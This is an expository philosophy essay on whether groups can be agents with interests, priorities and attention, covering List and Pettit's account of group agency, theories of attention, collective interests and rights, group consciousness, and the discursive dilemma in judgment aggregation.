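# Collective interests, collective attention, and whether groups can be agents with priorities

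## Agents, interests, priorities and attention

Collective agency is the capacity of a group to pursue goals as a group. Philosophers dispute whether any group has it, but people routinely say that a company wants a bigger share of the market, that a committee overlooked the best applicant, or that a government has its priorities wrong, just as they would of a single person. The philosopher Christian List notes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that economists also apply models of a rational actor to firms, and that one school of international relations applies them to states. Whether a group literally wants or attends to anything depends partly on what those verbs mean and partly on how the group works.

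For example, a university department might set up a hiring committee of five to fill one post. "The committee wants a statistician" could mean that most members want one, or that they voted for one, perhaps as a compromise that nobody much likes. "The committee paid attention to teaching experience" might mean that each member looked for it in the applications, or that it took up most of the meeting.

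The users of a social platform are a looser group. There are millions of them, most have never met, and they have no chair and no vote. "The users want their posts in order of date" reports what many of them would choose one by one. "The users' attention went to the earthquake" most naturally adds up views or minutes. (What the company behind the platform wants is another matter, and so is what its ranking software promotes.)

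A programmer might ask a team of AI agents for a faster version of a program. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among eight others, collects their results and returns a single version. If someone says that the team "wants" the program to pass its tests, the goal might belong to the programmer, the orchestrator or the team as a whole, and each of the eight may hold only part of it. "It didn't attend to security" is also ambiguous, because perhaps no agent checked, or perhaps one did and its finding wasn't passed on.

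### Conditions for agency

Much of the debate about groups starts from *Group Agency* (2011), a book by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit. Their definition of an agent is minimal and doesn't require a brain. An agent has representations, which encode how things are, and goals, which encode how things should be. It can also act to pursue its goals in line with its representations. List gives the example of someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it.

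List and Pettit's own example of an agent is a simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright, which Pettit (2023) describes in *Five elements of group agency*. Its receptors keep scanning a table top and register whether each object is standing or lying on its side. When a bottle is down, the robot rolls towards it, grasps it and levers it up, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. The robot can fail in its representations, as when odd lighting causes it to misjudge a bottle's position, or in its actions, as when it reaches for a bottle at the table's edge and knocks it to the floor. Pettit thinks it is still an agent so long as it is reliable in normal circumstances.

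An agent has to keep pursuing its goal when circumstances change in significant ways. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to call it an agent, because it copes only with changes in the angle of the light.

A system can also go wrong by contradicting itself. If the robot registered a bottle as upright and fallen at once, its program would direct it both to lift the bottle and to leave it alone. List and Pettit therefore require "a modicum of rationality" (quoted in Champagne's 2014 review of their book). An agent's attitudes must by and large fit the facts, one another and what the agent does. This standard has to be vague, since people often hold inconsistent beliefs and are still agents. It is harder for groups to meet than it looks, because majority votes on linked questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent (the discursive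 dilemma).

Acting together does not by itself meet these conditions. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a chain into the water and save a drowning child. But suppose they had been out hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. Nothing about the group as such determines what it would have done, and one could only guess what plan those particular people would have come up with. A corporation or a club, by contrast, has procedures that determine what it would do across a range of situations, even when its personnel change.

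It is useful to ask Pettit's question about the opening cases. If the hiring committee's first choice turns down the post, the committee's rules may determine whether the second choice gets the offer or the department advertises again. For the platform's users, one can only forecast what a great many individuals would do. List thinks that treating the pedestrians now on a street as one agent would not improve any explanation, and the users look similar. For the AI team, the answer depends on how the orchestrator handles problems such as two agents' changes breaking each other, and someone would have to test that. None of this shows that the committee is an agent over and above its five members. Philosophers dispute whether even large corporations are agents in that sense.

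Pauer-Studer (2016), in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, argues that the robot is not an agent in the full sense and has beliefs and desires only metaphorically. In her view, an agent asks whether it has a reason to act on a desire and chooses its procedures in light of its own norms, whereas the robot just runs its program. She thinks organizations committed to principles of their own can meet this strict standard. The choice of definition may therefore matter most for the AI team, which could satisfy List and Pettit's conditions but not hers.

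Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, holds that an AI system also needs some unity of purpose to count as an agent. Pacherie's *Agency* (2026) still discusses the minimal conditions for simple agents. Champagne objects, with some justice, that List and Pettit explain little when they define a representational state as one that "plays the role of depicting the world". But their conditions apply to people, machines and organizations in the same terms, which makes them a sensible place to start.

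### Interest, preference and priority

"What it wants" is ambiguous even for one person. Suppose a member of the hiring committee ranks the statistician above the economist. That ranking is a preference. But hiring the economist would be in her interest, meaning that it would make things go better for her whether or not she wants it. Unknown to her, the economist would take over the evening course that is ruining her health, and the statistician would not. The night before the meeting, she opens neither candidate's file because she gives priority to a grant report due at midnight, although she cares far more about who gets the post.

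A priority is the place or weight that one concern gets over others when not all of them can be served at once. Preference is similar, since it also puts things in order, and an economist might fairly say that someone who gives priority to a report tonight simply prefers to finish it. But a person can also prefer one candidate to another with no decision to make and nothing at stake.

Priorities therefore matter only when something is scarce. If each of the 120 files takes twenty minutes, reading them all takes forty hours. A member who has forty hours can read them in any order, but one who has only ten will get through thirty files, so the order determines which applicants have a chance. The same is true of money and computing power.

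According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, some of the most influential theories hold that attention is selective because the brain can process only so much, while others trace its selectivity to the need for a single coherent course of action. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl rejects the first explanation in *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*. He argues that if attention existed to protect a small brain from too much information, earthworms would need it more than people do, and he thinks they have none. He also argues that a mind with all of Google's servers would need priorities more than ours does, because it would have more to organize.

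The earthworm is weak evidence, since a worm also takes in far less than a person. The servers are a better argument, but they show that processing is not the only thing that can run short. In an *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* article, the philosopher Wayne Wu uses the fable of Buridan's donkey, which stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves unless it picks one. The donkey can see both bales but can't walk to both at once. Similarly, an orchestrator with a thousand more agents would still have to return one version of the program.

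### Two accounts of attention in one person

Watzl and Wu have each developed a theory of attention. In *Structures of the Mind*, Watzl compares a mind to a newspaper. Suppose someone is reading a page, dimly aware of the colour of the window, hearing music, wanting coffee and worrying about something. These mental states are the stories. Attention is the layout rather than another story, and it puts one state on the front page and another in the small print. To attend is to keep adjusting or maintaining that layout. When a person's attention shifts from the words on the page to the colour of the window, both experiences stay in the mind and only their places in the layout change.

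The basic relation in this theory is "has at least as much priority as", written a ≥ b for mental states a and b, which Watzl models on the economists' notion of weak preference. State a has strictly more priority than b when a ≥ b but not b ≥ a, and the two have equal priority when both hold. In intense concentration one state ranks above all the rest, while all states rank equally in the most diffuse attention, as when someone on holiday takes in a whole landscape. Watzl does not define the relation further because he thinks any attempt would be circular or run into counterexamples.

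He also insists that attention is not an attitude like belief or desire. In *Is attention a non-propositional attitude?* he argues that a complete list of a person's attitudes at some moment would still leave out how those attitudes are organized.

On Watzl's account, attention and priorities are nearly the same subject. According to the University of Oslo's description of Watzl's book, "attention is prioritizing". If to attend is to keep one's mental states in an order of priority, then anyone who knows the full order also knows what the person is attending to, and how closely. Attention and priorities still differ in two ways. The order covers only what is going on in the mind now, so a lifelong commitment to good teaching is not attention while the person who holds it sleeps. And a phone that beeps in a cinema can go to the top of the order against its owner's will, so that what has priority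 in her mind at that moment is not what she would say her priorities are.

Wu defines attention in terms of behaviour, as mentally selecting something in order to respond to it. His definition has four elements: a subject, a mode of attending, a target and a response. In a classic 1953 experiment, Cherry played people two streams of speech through headphones, one in each ear, and asked them to repeat only one. Here the subject is the listener, the mode is hearing, the target is the chosen stream and the response is repeating it. Selection counts as attention only if it guides what the subject does. Cells in the retina select certain wavelengths of light, but nobody calls that attending. Wu holds that acting at all means solving what he calls the Many-Many Problem, in which an agent faces many things to respond to and many possible responses, and must link one to another.

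Priority plays a different role in Wu's account. Wu describes influences on which of the possible targets a person selects, including the person's intentions, how conspicuous an object is and the memory of past rewards. Some researchers think that the brain combines such influences into a "priority map" of the surrounding space. The map helps to explain what a person attends to, but attention is the selection that follows. Psychologists who study visual distraction make a similar distinction. *Terms of debate*, which gives consensus definitions, defines attentional priority as the probability that a stimulus will receive attention relative to others.

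Watzl objects that attending can't be a kind of selecting, because selecting is something one can finish and attending isn't. Someone who was selecting a pair of jeans when the shop closed may never have selected any, whereas someone who was attending to the jeans did attend to them. The observation is correct, but it is about English verbs, and the objection is weaker if the selection has to last as long as the response.

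Some psychologists would drop the word "attention" altogether. *No one knows what attention is* (2019) argues that the word has too many meanings to refer to a single system, and that researchers use it both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. Wu answers that in all the standard experiments, a subject selects a target in order to respond. That seems enough to justify keeping the word as a name for this function, whatever the brain turns out to contain. Groups could perform the same function, even though they have no brain of their own.

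### Summative and non-summative readings

Many statements about groups are harmless summaries of facts about their members. "People who buy Swedish cars are safety-conscious" means that enough of the buyers are. On the simplest version of this summative reading, a group has a trait if and only if all or most of its members have it. *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (Miranda Fricker, 2009) takes this version from Reza Lahroodi. A non-summative account denies that it is always true.

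One of Fricker's counterexamples is a debating society whose members are all prejudiced, but in opposing and evenly balanced ways. Their prejudices cancel out in debate, so the society is neutral even though none of its members is. The philosopher Isabel Kaeslin repeats the case in *Virtuous Collective Attention* (2024) as proof that some collective phenomena cannot be understood just by adding up facts about individual members.

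Fricker puts more weight on another example, the committee of an amateur dramatics society. Its members are committed to the society's survival as committee members, but as residents they are tired of losing their parking spaces every Thursday evening and would not mind if the society folded. She concludes that the group has a commitment that every member, as a private individual, lacks. A defender of the summative view can answer that each member does have the commitment when acting as a member, so the group's commitment might still be the sum of the members' commitments. Fricker replies that attitudes people hold only as members already presuppose the group. The debating society example avoids this dispute because nobody in it is neutral in any role.

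Fricker points out that the society's neutrality is an accident and does not come from any sensitivity to fairness, so she would not call it a virtue. She also grants that the members' prejudices fully explain it. The society can be neutral without representing anything or having a goal, so a group can have a feature that no member has without being an agent.

A claim about an event can be true on one of the two readings and false on the other. Suppose one of the eight AI agents spots a security hole and mentions it in its report, but the orchestrator leaves the remark out of its summary. "The team noticed the hole" is false on the simple summative reading, since only one agent did. If all eight had reported the hole and the orchestrator had left out every mention, the sentence would be true on that reading, even though the team would have handed back the same faulty program.

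## What it means for a group to have an interest

A university department may have an interest in hiring a statistician even if nobody in it wants one, since an interest is whatever would make things go better. The phrase "the department's interest" doesn't specify who would benefit. It could refer to the separate interests of the people who work there, to something they can only have together, or to how the department itself fares.

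### Three kinds of collective interest

In the simplest case, a group has an interest because its members' interests happen to coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the example of a city where heavy traffic makes walking dangerous. Every pedestrian would be safer with a network of walkways, and the pedestrians' interest in walkways is just the total of these individual interests. They don't have to know one another, make decisions together or belong to anything.

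Some goods are good for one person only if other people enjoy them too. The legal theorist Denise Réaume calls these participatory goods, and her examples include friendship, a team game and a convivial party. Clean air is not a participatory good. A town can hardly supply it to one resident without supplying it to all, but it would be just as good for each resident if it did nothing for the others. By contrast, a guest can't enjoy a party much if nobody else does. The interest in a good party still belongs to each guest, although none of them could satisfy it alone.

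An interest of the group itself would be different again. A football club that aims to win as often as possible has an interest in fielding its strongest team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this may mean dropping a member who is playing badly. He shares in the club's interest as a member, but he also has a personal interest in keeping his place. The club also remains the same club after every current player has left, so its interests can't simply be those of this season's members.

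The club's interest could conflict with one that all its members share. Suppose it has 200 members, a developer offers 10 million pounds for the ground it owns, and its rules allow the members to close the club and divide the money. Each would get 50,000 pounds and could join another club a mile away. If all of them would be better off that way, they share an interest in closing the club. But if the club has an interest in its own survival, that interest favours turning the developer down.

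It isn't obvious that the club has such an interest. The philosopher Dwight Newman holds that a group's interests lie in whatever makes its life go better as a group, which leaves open what a good life for a group would be. In 1938, Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity now known as the March of Dimes to fight polio. Once there was a vaccine, the charity turned to birth defects instead of closing. Whether that was good for the charity depends on whether its good lies in its original purpose or in continuing to exist. The people who run an organization often have their own reasons, such as their salaries, to prefer the second answer.

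Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew a related contrast in *The Social Contract* (1762) between the will of all, which is the sum of what citizens want for private reasons, and the general will, which concerns only the common interest. The two can differ even when a vote is unanimous. Suppose all five members of the hiring committee vote for the same candidate, each because that candidate would take over a course the member hates teaching. Their vote expresses the will of all, but the general will concerns which candidate would be best for the department. The committee could also vote on that question. Rousseau wanted citizens to vote this way, on whether a law serves the common interest rather than whether it suits them.

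Rousseau also describes the general will as what remains after the pluses and minuses among private wills cancel out. Everyone might want lower taxes for himself and higher ones for his neighbours. Those wishes cancel, and a shared interest in roads remains. On that reading, the common interest is one that individuals share. But elsewhere he describes the political community as a collective body with a life and a will of its own, which sounds more like the football club. On either reading, a majority can be wrong about the general will, and critics have long worried about rulers who claim to know it better than voters do.

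### Rights that rest on combined interests

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain how a group can have rights without having interests beyond those of its members. On his general theory, someone has a right if some aspect of his or her well-being is a sufficient reason to place other people under a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his three conditions for a collective right. First, the interests of human beings must justify the duty. Second, those interests must be people's interests, as members of a group, in a public good, and the right must be a right to that good. Third, no single member's interest in that good can be enough alone to justify the duty.

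One pedestrian's safety doesn't oblige a city to build miles of walkway, but the safety of 200,000 pedestrians might. If so, they together hold a right that none of them holds alone. The weight of that right depends partly on how many people hold it, which makes some philosophers uneasy. But it would be strange to ignore numbers when, for example, a city decides which minority languages to offer services in at public expense.

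On Raz's account, the members hold a right of this kind together, and it rests on their interests rather than on any interest of the group itself. The account therefore does not easily explain the football club, where the members have an interest in dropping a weak player only because the club does. It also implies that the holder of the right changes whenever someone joins or leaves, though this matters little in practice if the newcomers have much the same interests. Preda's more basic objection, in *Group rights and shared interests*, is that even where shared interests can justify rights, these are more plausibly rights that the members hold individually. To get a right of the group, she argues, one has to assume a collective interest that doesn't reduce to the interests of its members.

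Raz could answer that his third condition rules out separate rights, because no single pedestrian's interest is strong enough to support one. This answer seems right for the walkways. The objection still shows that Raz has not described an interest belonging to the group, but that is a defect only if such interests exist and carry moral weight.

### Why a shared interest may not lead to action

The pedestrians could also pay for the walkways themselves. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group usually won't pay for a shared benefit like this, even when every member would gain.

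Let V be the value of a project to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the value that goes to one member. That member gains F × V from the project, so will pay for all of it only if F × V is greater than C, that is, only if F is greater than C/V.

Suppose a project costs 1,000 and is worth 5,000 to a group of 100 equal members. The group would gain 4,000, but each member's share of the benefit is only 50, so anyone who paid for the project alone would lose 950. Olson's condition requires a share of more than 1,000/5,000, or one fifth. In a group of four equal members, each would get 1,250, so any one of them would gain by paying the full cost, though each would prefer that somebody else paid. A group of 100 could also get its project if one member, perhaps a big landowner, received 30% of the benefit.

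The members could split the bill, with each paying 10 and receiving a benefit of 50. But if they can build the project in small pieces, each 10 spent produces benefits of 50 for the whole group, of which the contributor receives only 0.50, so a member loses by contributing whatever the others do. An all-or-nothing project is more promising. If the members agree that nobody pays unless everybody does, each contribution decides whether the project happens, and paying 10 to get 50 makes sense. However, somebody has to organize the agreement, and a single holdout can prevent it from working.

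Olson concluded that large groups act on their common interests only if something else gives members a reason to contribute. Some trade unions made membership compulsory, for example, and American farm organizations offered their members cheap insurance.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many groups that had solved problems of this sort for themselves. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) is mostly about pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, where the temptation is to take too much rather than to pay too little. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of the fines. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers drew lots for their starting places each September and then moved along by one place a day, so everyone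 got a turn at the best spots. Enforcement took little effort, because any fisher whose place was taken had a strong reason to complain.

In the arrangements that lasted, it was clear who could use the resource, the users had a say in the rules, they or people answerable to them monitored its use, and penalties started small. Ostrom and her colleagues also found in laboratory experiments that groups sharing a resource did much better when their members could talk, even when nothing enforced their promises.

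Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had endured, so they show that groups can solve the problem but not how often they do. She also described failures, including two other Turkish fisheries. Her groups had between about 50 and 15,000 members, far fewer than a social platform has users. Her evidence counts heavily against the assumption that only a government or a private owner can change what each member stands to gain or lose. It doesn't overturn Olson's arithmetic, since fines and watchful neighbours work by changing those gains and losses.

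### Whether a group's interests count in themselves

If the club's 200 members sell their football ground, they may wrong the neighbours or the children who hoped to play there, but it is less clear whether they could wrong the club itself. List and Pettit think that some groups are agents, and even persons in the sense that they can take on obligations and hold others to theirs. But List and Pettit think a group matters morally only because of what it does for people, or for other creatures that can feel.

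In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) restates the view that any right of a group must ultimately protect the rights or promote the interests of individuals. An oil company should answer for its spills, but that doesn't entitle it to the rights of a human being. Its right to make contracts is easy to justify because people benefit from it, but its right to free speech is more doubtful. In *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court held that some free-speech rights protect corporations' political spending. On List's view, that protection would be justified only if it were good for individuals.

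Briggs, in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), thinks List and Pettit can use the philosophy of mind to show that groups are fit to bear legal rights and responsibilities, but objects to their views about the value of granting them. List later took a central criticism to be that, because he and Pettit define agency in the same way for people and corporations, they must explain why only people matter in themselves. They say in their book that individuals create and organize group agents. If this is meant to be the explanation, it fails, as Collins points out in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*. Parents create and organize their children, but it doesn't follow that the case for children's rights rests with parents alone.

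Ordinary moral judgments about organizations are also hard to reconcile. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, observe that it would be absurd for Goldman Sachs to demand a vote, or for Standard Oil to claim a right to life when a court proposed to break it up. But someone who signs a contract with the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and then does nothing seems to wrong the university. And a successful lawyer who grew up in an orphanage seems to owe it something when it runs short of money.

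Lovett and Riedener argue that the lawyer's debt isn't really to the particular people who raised him, since those people may all have left, they may only have been doing their jobs, and he couldn't settle the debt by sending them flowers. They also doubt that organizations have a moral status of their own, because if being a rational agent is enough to give Oxford a claim to the programme, it should also be enough to give Goldman Sachs a claim to a vote.

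One proposed solution is that people have an interest in taking part in successful group agency, such as running a good restaurant together. Breaking a promise to Oxford to set up a programme makes it harder for Oxford to act successfully, which sets back the interests of those who now work there. Strictly speaking, the promisor owes the duty to them and not to the university, but fulfils it by setting up the programme.

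This accounts for the cases neatly, especially the fact that the debt stays with the organization when its staff change. But Lovett and Riedener say that taking part in a group's actions is good for people only if they do it willingly. An orphanage with a resentful staff would therefore seem to have a weaker claim on the lawyer, which is awkward because it did just as much for him.

They also assume that organizations have no welfare. Many philosophers accept the argument that only a conscious being can have welfare, that no organization is conscious, and that no organization therefore has interests of the kind that matter morally. On this view, Goldman Sachs has interests only in the sense that a plant has an interest in good light. The philosopher Kendy Hess, whom Collins quotes, makes a similar point about rights. She says that if people could not suffer hunger or humiliation, it wouldn't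 really matter whether anyone respected their property or listened to them.

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, and a company can want a bigger market share, then a company can be better or worse off without being conscious. But by the same reasoning, Goldman Sachs would be worse off without a vote if it wanted one, and few people would think it had a grievance. It seems more sensible to conclude that this sort of welfare doesn't matter in the way a person's does. The case against giving a group's welfare that kind of importance then depends on whether groups are conscious.

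### Group consciousness

List separates two things people mean by consciousness. One is awareness, which is having information and being able to use and report it. He is willing to say that the FBI is aware of a fact in an investigation. The other is experience, such as feeling pain or seeing red, and he argues that groups have little or none of it.

His argument relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to the theory, how conscious a system is depends on how far its parts work as a single whole, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). In the simplified version List uses, one divides the system into two parts, A and B, fixes A's present state and sets B's at random. The uncertainty about A's next state, in bits, shows how much A depends on B. One then repeats this with A and B swapped and adds the two figures. Φ is the total for the division where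 that total is smallest, after allowing for the sizes of the parts. For example, Φ is 2 for two switches that each copy the other's last position, and 0 if each switch only reverses its own.

List expects Φ to be low for a company or a state, for three reasons. Large organizations consist of departments that depend on one another much less than the people within each department do. A board of directors would still function fairly well if part of it behaved at random, because the other members would respond sensibly. And most of the information processing in an organization happens inside its members' heads. He does not calculate Φ for any actual group, but he thinks it would be far lower than for a mouse's brain.

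Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to produce consciousness, and the theory can explain this by how the two are wired. But it remains controversial, and other theories give different answers about groups. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to a central exchange that gathers information and sends it around the system, and an organization could have such an exchange. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group consciousness too quickly even on his own terms, because groups could in principle integrate information to the degree required. List allows that a science-fiction group might do so.

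Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Materialism is the view that people are conscious because of how their matter is organized, with no need for an immaterial soul. Materialists generally agree that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of aliens who behaved much as people do. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths, join human companies and enjoy Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects, none of which understands Shakespeare. If these aliens are conscious, then a conscious being can have separate animals as its parts. And if a rabbit is conscious, a conscious being doesn't have to be very clever. He thinks the United States has all the kinds of properties that materialists usually look for in a conscious being.

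One reply is that a conscious being can't be made up of other conscious beings. Tononi's theory includes such a rule: when one system lies inside another, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. In a company, that would presumably be each employee. Schwitzgebel objects that a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, could then integrate more information than any voter's brain. At some point, a single extra postal vote would make every voter lose consciousness without changing how any of them behaved. The philosopher François Kammerer has proposed a different principle for ruling out group consciousness, but Schwitzgebel argues in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that it is ad hoc and may not exclude even existing groups.

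The ballot example is a strong argument against Tononi's rule, but List doesn't need the rule. He needs only the claims that consciousness requires a high Φ and that groups have a low one. He thinks Schwitzgebel relies on a looser notion of integration, on which the United States does score well. Nobody has shown which notion is the right one for consciousness. But the weakest part of Schwitzgebel's case is the step from the insect-filled aliens to the United States, because the aliens hold conversations and describe their experiences, and the United States does nothing comparable except through people who speak for it.

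Collins agrees that groups have no separate stream of experience but thinks they can have feelings through their members. Suppose a university falls in the international rankings, and a lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings feels humiliated in her role because the university's culture requires it. Collins says that the humiliation is the university's, and that it can give the university its own right not to be shamed. But Collins also accepts that there is only one feeling and one subject who has it. This makes her conclusion hard to believe, because the lecturer is the one who feels humiliated, whatever role she is in.

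Other philosophers think that groups matter for reasons that have nothing to do with experience. *Social groups and normative individualism* argues that social groups can be objects of moral concern in their own right because of their effects on the future. Miodrag Jovanović holds that nations and linguistic or religious communities can have a value that doesn't depend on their members' well-being. Suppose a small language dies out because its speakers' children all prefer another one and do better in it. On Jovanović's view, something valuable may have disappeared even if nobody is worse off. But the Grand Canyon is also valuable, and it has no interests, so a reason to preserve a community doesn't by itself show that its disappearance would be bad for the community.

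## How members' judgments become a group's judgments

A group can't pursue its interests, or any other goal, without some view of its circumstances. Pettit's robot would be stuck if it registered a bottle as both upright and fallen, and so would a committee that judged an applicant both qualified and unqualified. Most groups form their views by applying an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average, to their members' judgments.

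Combining members' judgments can work very well when the group has a single question to answer. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) recounts a competition that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which about 800 visitors to an English farm fair guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses varied a lot, but the median (the middle guess when they are listed from lowest to highest) was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Combining judgments is harder when a group has several questions to answer and its answers to some limit what it can consistently say about the others.

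### Consistent members, inconsistent majorities

In one of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts judge whether the concentration of greenhouse gases will exceed 650 parts per million in 2050 (p), whether the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice that year (q), and whether q will be true if p is.

| Statement | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Panel, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts, 2 to 1 |
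| If p then q | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts, 2 to 1 |
| q | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects, 2 to 1 |

Each expert is being reasonable. Expert 2 expects the gas but doubts that it would melt all the ice, while expert 3 thinks it would but doesn't expect so much of it. Yet the panel accepts p, accepts "if p then q" and rejects q, each time by two votes to one. A shipping company that asked the panel about q would be told to expect ice, but if it asked about the other two statements and inferred q from the answers, it would plan for open water.

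This is the discursive dilemma, and it arises here because the two majorities in favour are different pairs of people, with only expert 1 in both. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in courts in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces a similar one back to the mathematician Poisson in 1837. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One of three judges accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge would hold him liable.

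Members of a group can unanimously reject a conclusion even when a majority accepts each of the premises for it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device to protect against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the loss. If each of three employees doubts a different one of these points, a majority accepts each point, but all three oppose giving up the money.

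Majority voting always gives consistent results for some sets of questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can produce a contradiction if and only if the agenda contains three or more statements that can't all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped, such as p, "if p then q" and "not q". Two contradictory statements can't both win a majority, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to believe both.

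The same thing happens with numbers. Dietrich and List imagine another panel of three experts estimating a country's productivity, employment and GDP for a future year. GDP is productivity (output per worker) multiplied by employment (the number of workers), and each expert's figures fit this equation.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
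| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The median estimates of productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Averages are inconsistent too. The average estimates of productivity (103,000 euros) and employment (30 million) imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, but the average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion. This is because the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products.

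### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can solve this problem while meeting some modest-looking conditions. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two unconnected statements, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation.

Three of the conditions concern the group's judgments. The group must take a side on every question (completeness), never accept both a statement and its negation (consistency), and accept any statement on the agenda that follows from others it accepts (deductive closure). The rest concern the rule. Universal domain requires the rule to work for every combination of views members might hold, provided each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Anonymity means that the result depends on how many members hold a view, not on which members they are. Systematicity means that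 the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The proof starts with a group of three in which one member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and another only Q. P, Q and "not both P and Q" then have two supporters each, so by anonymity and systematicity the group must treat all three statements alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", and by deductive closure it must then accept P after all. The same argument works for larger odd-numbered groups, because adding pairs of people, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, keeps support for the three statements equal. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept "P and Q" while the other half reject it, so the group would have to accept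 both that statement and its negation, or neither.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, and List and Pettit call it demanding. It isn't obvious why a panel's view on GDP should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment. But later theorems rely on weaker conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the impossibility remains if one replaces anonymity with the requirement that nobody be a dictator. It also remains for rules that treat different questions differently, provided that the questions have close enough logical links, the group's answer to each question depends only on members' answers to it, and the group adopts any set of views that its members hold unanimously. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining rankings is a special case of that result. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* contains a version that covers numerical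 estimates like those for GDP, and *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) addresses judgments about what is possible or necessary.

In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) object that the conditions don't naturally describe real groups. That seems right, since members of real committees persuade one another, defer to the chair and put off awkward questions. But the theorem still helps us understand real groups, because a committee that reliably reaches consistent judgments must be breaking at least one of the conditions, and its members may want to know which.

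### Ways out

A common solution is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. The court would vote on the contract and on the breach, find a majority for each, and hold the defendant liable. Its decision would then follow from reasons the court accepts, which is valuable for any body that has to justify its decisions. But this gives up systematicity, because the group votes on some questions and deduces its answers to the others. The group may also have to overrule a majority on the conclusion. In the electrocution case it would overrule everyone, and the employees would lose a pay rise they all wanted to keep.

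The group also has to agree on which questions are the premises. Productivity and employment seem the natural choice for the economic panel, and their medians give a GDP of 2,756 billion. But a panel that trusted its GDP and employment figures more could start from those and get a productivity of about 111,500 euros per worker instead of 106,000. Dietrich and List warn that for something like the climate, where many variables affect one another, there may be no clear way to decide which are basic.

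A group could instead vote only on the conclusion. The court would find for the defendant, and the employees would keep their pay rise. This gives up completeness, since the court as a body would have no view on whether there was a contract or a breach. That may not matter if people care only about the verdict and the judges can keep their reasons private, but it would if a later case depended on whether the same contract was valid.

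Many groups face linked questions at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Unless it is willing to borrow, its earlier promises commit it to the spending cuts, whatever most of its members now think. Letting earlier judgments bind later ones keeps the party consistent, but it makes the outcome depend on the order of the questions.

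The climate panel's views depend on the order in which it votes. If it votes on p and then on "if p then q", it has to accept q and ends up with expert 1's views. If it votes on p and on q first, it has to reject "if p then q", as expert 2 does. If it leaves p until last, it has to reject p, as expert 3 does. Someone who controlled the agenda could therefore choose which expert's views the panel adopted.

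Delegation is simpler. If one person with consistent views decides everything, the group's views will be consistent too, but this gives up anonymity because nobody else's judgment counts. Companies often use a milder version, in which directors have the authority to resolve contradictions but shareholders can revolt. A group could also appoint someone to step in only when the votes conflict. That would leave more decisions to the members, but it gives up systematicity as well as anonymity.

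In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe a procedure that uses provisional votes. The members take a straw vote on each new question and compare the result with what the group has already accepted. If there is a contradiction, they discuss which of the conflicting judgments to give up, and they may revise an old one. This is more flexible than voting on premises, because the members don't have to decide in advance which questions come first. But it lacks systematicity, and two groups whose members cast identical straw votes could end up with different views.

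It also might not work. If the climate experts all stuck to their opinions, expert 1 would want the panel to revise its answer on q, expert 2 its answer on "if p then q", and expert 3 its answer on p. A vote on what to revise would end in a three-way tie. Somebody would have to change their mind, or the group would need a tie-breaking rule, which would move it back towards delegation.

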